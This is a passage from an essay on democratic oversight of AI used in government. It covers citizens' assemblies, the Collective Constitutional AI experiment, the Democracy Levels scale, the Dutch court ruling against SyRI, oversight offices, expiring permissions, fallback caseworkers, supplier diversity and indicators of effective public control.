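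*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers and federalism to advanced AI systems, which it counts as a fourth kind of actor beside people, states and companies. Dividing power is sensible, but calling software an actor could make it easier for a ministry that set a harmful target to blame its benefits software.

### Letting citizens set the targets

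A school authority that both sets its AI tutor's target and judges the results may not notice that class discussion is disappearing. A *citizens' assembly*, a group of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence and debate before deciding, could set the target instead and revise it every few years. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 such residents met for four full days and made 20 proposals on AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Their proposals are not binding.

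Members of the public have also written rules for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a list of principles for their behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to produce one. The group was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

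The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started from 21 examples and had to vote on about 30 statements before contributing one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

A simple majority vote would have let the larger camp overrule the smaller one. Instead, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

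score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475. One with 90% and 80% scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. It was a research model, but Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

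The experiment is good evidence that a thousand strangers can write workable rules for an AI model. It is weaker evidence of public control, because Anthropic remained free to ignore the rules. The participants also voted without meeting to discuss them, and the organisers decided what was relevant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even for users who reject them. The scoring rule protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it does not protect people who disagree with both.

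OpenAI has used public input to change the rules for its products. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the company's written rules. The people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. After an internal review of the disagreements, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

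### How much power should an assembly have?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels, a scale for comparing such exercises. It runs from L0 to L5 according to how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The table applies the scale to the AI tutor in the imaginary country.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What this would mean for the tutor |
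|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The school authority alone decides what the tutor should aim at |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends rewarding discussion as well as test scores, and the authority does as it likes |
| L2 | Writes the decision | The assembly's target takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds the authority | The authority must adopt the target unless it is unlawful or technically impossible |
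| L4 | Starts automatically | A new binding assembly meets whenever the authority replaces the tutor's model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

Anthropic's experiment reached L1 at most. With a promise to adopt the result, the same procedure could have been L3.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues ask separately whether the members are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public accepts the process. A badly run assembly at L3 would force schools to adopt a bad target. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, operates at L4 even though Meta did not design it to represent users.

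Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid them. Decisions about the tutor meet this test, because most families can't choose another school system. The authority could start at L3, with a two-year mandate covering only the tutor's targets. Parents and teachers could then see whether the assembly had made good choices before parliament made the arrangement permanent. Paying 100 members €150 a day for six days would cost €90,000, which is small for a national school system. Delay is a larger drawback, since the authority could not change the target whenever it wanted.

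Assembly members may also arrive with opinions they got from the feed, and relying on a chatbot for briefings would make this worse. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), suggests that members could hear experts under adversarial questioning, which would at least expose them to competing accounts. He also wants a national assembly on AI to meet at intervals instead of continuously, so that it doesn't compete with parliament. Parliament should also be able to abolish it, because voters can remove members of parliament but not people chosen by lot.

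### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

An assembly can't correct a system that the government keeps secret. A Dutch court ended one such system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the government used to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud.

The law behind SyRI, which took effect in 2014, let cities and government agencies ask the welfare minister to combine their records on a neighbourhood's residents. It allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

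The software gave points for each warning sign, such as two benefit claimants who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. It gave more points for rarer signs. If a person's total passed a threshold and government analysts agreed that the case deserved investigation, the minister issued a risk report. Officials could keep this report for two years without telling the person. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

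A coalition of civil liberties groups and others sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records. But it would not show the court the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew its criteria. The judges therefore could not check the government's description.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link records to fight it. However, outsiders could not verify how SyRI selected people or rule out that it was singling out immigrants or the poor. Analysts checked for errors before the minister issued a report, but the court found this insufficient, partly because the final selection was also secret. No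 independent body had to review a whole project in advance, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The provisions on SyRI lost their binding effect. The government didn't appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, and several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

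This judgment struck down the rule itself, whereas each tribunal ruling on Robodebt struck down only one person's bill, but it came six years after the law took effect. The court did not order the government to publish the risk model or destroy the data, and it left in place the law that lets agencies share records. It awarded the winners €3,250.51 in costs, so a group without donors or a union behind it might never have sued.

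### An oversight power outside the executive

A permanent office could act without waiting for someone to raise the money to sue. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes the idea from Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, who wanted a "control" branch of government separate from the executive and the legislature. Sun thought a parliament would overuse the power to censure officials when the president's opponents held the majority and neglect it when his allies did. Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, which audits public bodies, impeaches officials and can demand corrections.

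Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a similar body that could stop a government AI system, restrict where officials use it or require changes. Most countries will not rewrite their constitutions for this, so he suggests an agency with a board that the legislature appoints and that ministers cannot dismiss at will. An advisory group is a much weaker check because ministers can ignore its advice. For example, the outside experts on Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026, give the government practical advice on its use of AI, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026).

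An oversight office with the power to suspend AI systems guards against a ministry that hides its system's faults or refuses to fix them. The office needs its own engineers, and it will sometimes suspend a system that was working well. To limit its power, parliament should let it suspend only public systems, never the news feed, and only for a few months at a time, with a right of appeal to a court.

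### Permissions that expire

Governments often buy AI systems the way they buy ordinary office software. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that a public body should need a specific law before it uses AI to make predictions about people, with lighter rules for less important uses. Parliament could also make this permission expire after, say, three years, mainly to protect against lock-in. The ministry would then have to justify keeping the system, whereas today critics have to prove that it does harm.

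Amsterdam did something similar with Smart Check, a system that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. The city described it in the public algorithm register as a pilot and promised to decide at the end whether it was better for residents. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city had corrected an ethnic bias in early tests, chosen a model that people could understand, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The system was still biased when the city tried it on real applications, and Amsterdam dropped it. The recipients' objections had not stopped the pilot, but the city could end it easily because it did not yet depend on the system.

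Renewal can easily become routine, because legislatures tend to renew powers they think the country can't do without. In 2008 the US Congress created a foreign surveillance power with an expiry date. It renewed the power in 2012 and 2018, and again in 2024, even though judges had by then found that the FBI misused it to search for information about Americans.

Sahoo would go further and give citizens' assemblies binding power over AI that affects culture. The assemblies would review each field every 18 months, and companies would need approval before releasing a new kind of system. For a news feed, this would be close to licensing the press, and a government that gained influence over the assembly could use it against critics. Expiring permissions suit ministries and schools better.

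### Staff who can take over

When permission to use an AI system expires, parliament can realistically refuse to renew it only if the ministry can work without the system. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives the example of Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system but social workers' loss of skills persisted.

The cost of keeping staff who can take over from the software depends on how fast the ministry needs to recover. If the number of trained staff can triple every two years, a ministry that once had 1,000 caseworkers must keep 112 practiced caseworkers to return to full strength within four years, or 334 to do so within two. The smaller group costs about 11% of the old payroll. It could decide a random ninth of all claims, which would keep it in practice and help the ministry check the software's decisions against human ones.

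Four years is too long to wait for rent money, so the ministry also needs a plan for the first week, when 112 people would have to find the most urgent claims and make partial payments on the rest. It can test this plan by switching the system off in one region for a few days each year without warning the staff. The US Naval Academy similarly resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 in case satellite signals failed.

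Keeping human caseworkers as a fallback will look wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong, and a finance minister who needs savings will see that software does their work for less. Parliament could protect the caseworkers by setting a minimum number of them in the law that permits the system.

### Different suppliers

If the ministry, the schools and the news platform use models from different companies, one company's mistake is less likely to mislead a citizen in all three. Estonia's school programme already uses two suppliers. This requires extra testing and more contracts, and sometimes means using a less accurate model.

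Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from different companies is not enough. The school authority should also test for shared errors before it buys. Suppose the ministry's model gets 500 of 10,000 questions about benefit law wrong. One candidate for the tutor gets 400 wrong, including 300 that the ministry's model also gets wrong. Another gets 600 wrong but shares only 60 of those errors. The first is more accurate on average, but the second would expose far more of the ministry's mistakes, because it correctly answers 440 of the questions the ministry's model gets wrong, compared with 200 for the first. An authority that compared only accuracy would choose the first without learning about this difference.

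Supplier diversity doesn't fix a bad target, since two different models told to close cases cheaply may both wear claimants out. It also fails if nobody can afford to switch suppliers. Ovadya and colleagues note that AI systems often don't work with one another's products, which makes switching difficult. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the supplier to keep records in a form that its competitors can read.

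### A human decision, or an AI delegate

The other checks protect citizens as a group, but a claimant with an unusual case may need a person to decide it. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The SyRI judges did not decide whether a risk report was such a decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as one if a lender relies on it heavily, so a company can't always avoid the law by having an employee approve the result.

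A right to a human decision restores claimants' ability to challenge decisions and costs less than human review of every case. If 10,000 of 100,000 claimants asked for one and each took two hours, the ministry would need about a dozen full-time officials. But the official must be able to question the claimant and look beyond the system's summary. Many people will not ask, so the ministry should offer a human decision in every refusal letter. It should also report repeated reversals to the oversight office, or claimants could keep winning individual cases while the faulty rule stays in force.

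AI delegates could help people who don't know what to ask for. A delegate could read a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and file an appeal within minutes. If it worked for thousands of claimants, it could also detect that they had all received the same wrong decision, which Robodebt's scattered victims discovered only slowly. An early, simple example is DoNotPay, a chatbot that began helping drivers contest parking fines in 2015. The company later advertised it as a robot lawyer, and in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether the chatbot performed like a lawyer.

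An AI delegate with the same errors as the ministry's system would advise a claimant to give up a good case. The ministry might also answer a flood of automated appeals with automated rejections, and richer people could pay for more persuasive delegates. Publicly funded delegates from an organisation that sells nothing to the ministry would avoid some of these problems. Letting delegates vote on their owners' behalf would be riskier, because a delegate might follow its owner's preferences from last year when she would have changed her mind if she had voted herself.

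### How to measure effective control

These checks are of little use if citizens can't tell whether they work. Sahoo proposes an index for culture that combines the share of popular content made by people, the share of selection decisions made by people, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse the results are. A large enough fall in any one of these within a year would trigger an official review. The index would help detect change, but it measures participation more than control, since a newspaper written entirely by people can still serve only its owner's interests.

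A more direct approach is to follow particular decisions and see what they change.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time from vote to outcome | Months from a binding vote until people's treatment changes | Similar changes take longer than they did before automation |
| Appeals that correct the rule | Share of repeatedly reversed errors that the ministry then fixes for everyone | Claimants win, but the same error returns |
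| Manual endurance | Share of urgent claims that staff decide on time during an unannounced shutdown | The share falls, or the ministry cancels the drill |
| Cost of leaving | Time and money needed to move a sample of cases to another supplier | Only the current supplier can run the service |
| Assembly decisions carried out | Share of an assembly's decisions in force a year later | The authority adopts only the ones it already favoured |

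Suppose parliament votes in March to give disabled claimants 30 more days to send in documents. The ministry issues the instruction in April, the supplier changes the software in September, and refusals for missing documents begin to fall in November. The vote took eight months to have an effect, five of them spent waiting for the supplier. If a similar change took three months when caseworkers handled claims, voters have lost some effective control, and the ministry knows to look for the cause in the supplier's delay.

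These indicators are also proxies, so a ministry could improve its figures by carrying out easy votes quickly and neglecting the hard ones. A national audit office should therefore choose which votes to measure at random, after parliament has passed them. It should also start collecting the figures while many offices still work without AI.

### Can slower institutions survive competition?

The strongest objection to these checks is that they take time and money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic procedures need not be slow and that good regulation may even speed up innovation, but a company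 that is already losing customers will not wait to see whether they are right.

The strength of the objection depends on who the rivals are. Welfare claimants can't move to a competing ministry. If a welfare ministry's administration costs 3% of what it pays out, and the checks make administration a fifth more expensive, the total bill rises by 0.6%, which won't make any country fall behind its rivals. Having an assembly set the tutor's targets won't do so either, and good schools may well make a country more competitive. Parliament can introduce these checks on its own, and the main threat to them is the next round of budget cuts.

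Some checks are also worth their price to a private company. A bank with a second supplier and staff who can work by hand will survive a failure that closes its rival for a week. But such failures are rare, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may prefer to take the risk.

News platforms are a harder case because one that let its users' assembly choose a calmer feed could lose readers to one that didn't. A voluntary check would therefore probably not last. A law can solve this if it covers every platform that serves the country's users, wherever the company is based. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies in this way. A small country has less leverage because a platform might leave. Sahoo suggests that countries recognise one another's standards, so that a company that meets them gains access to all their markets.

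International agreements matter most where states compete directly. A country that taxes AI profits heavily may see companies move elsewhere, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But such agreements are hard to enforce, because a government can inspect a rival's missile silos more easily than its software.

However, the soldiers and police who would have to enforce an election result mostly don't face that kind of competition. An air force may need automated defences to keep up with its enemies, but no foreign rival forces a government to automate the police who guard its parliament. A country could therefore keep people in those posts without waiting for an agreement, and the expense would be small compared with the value of what they protect.
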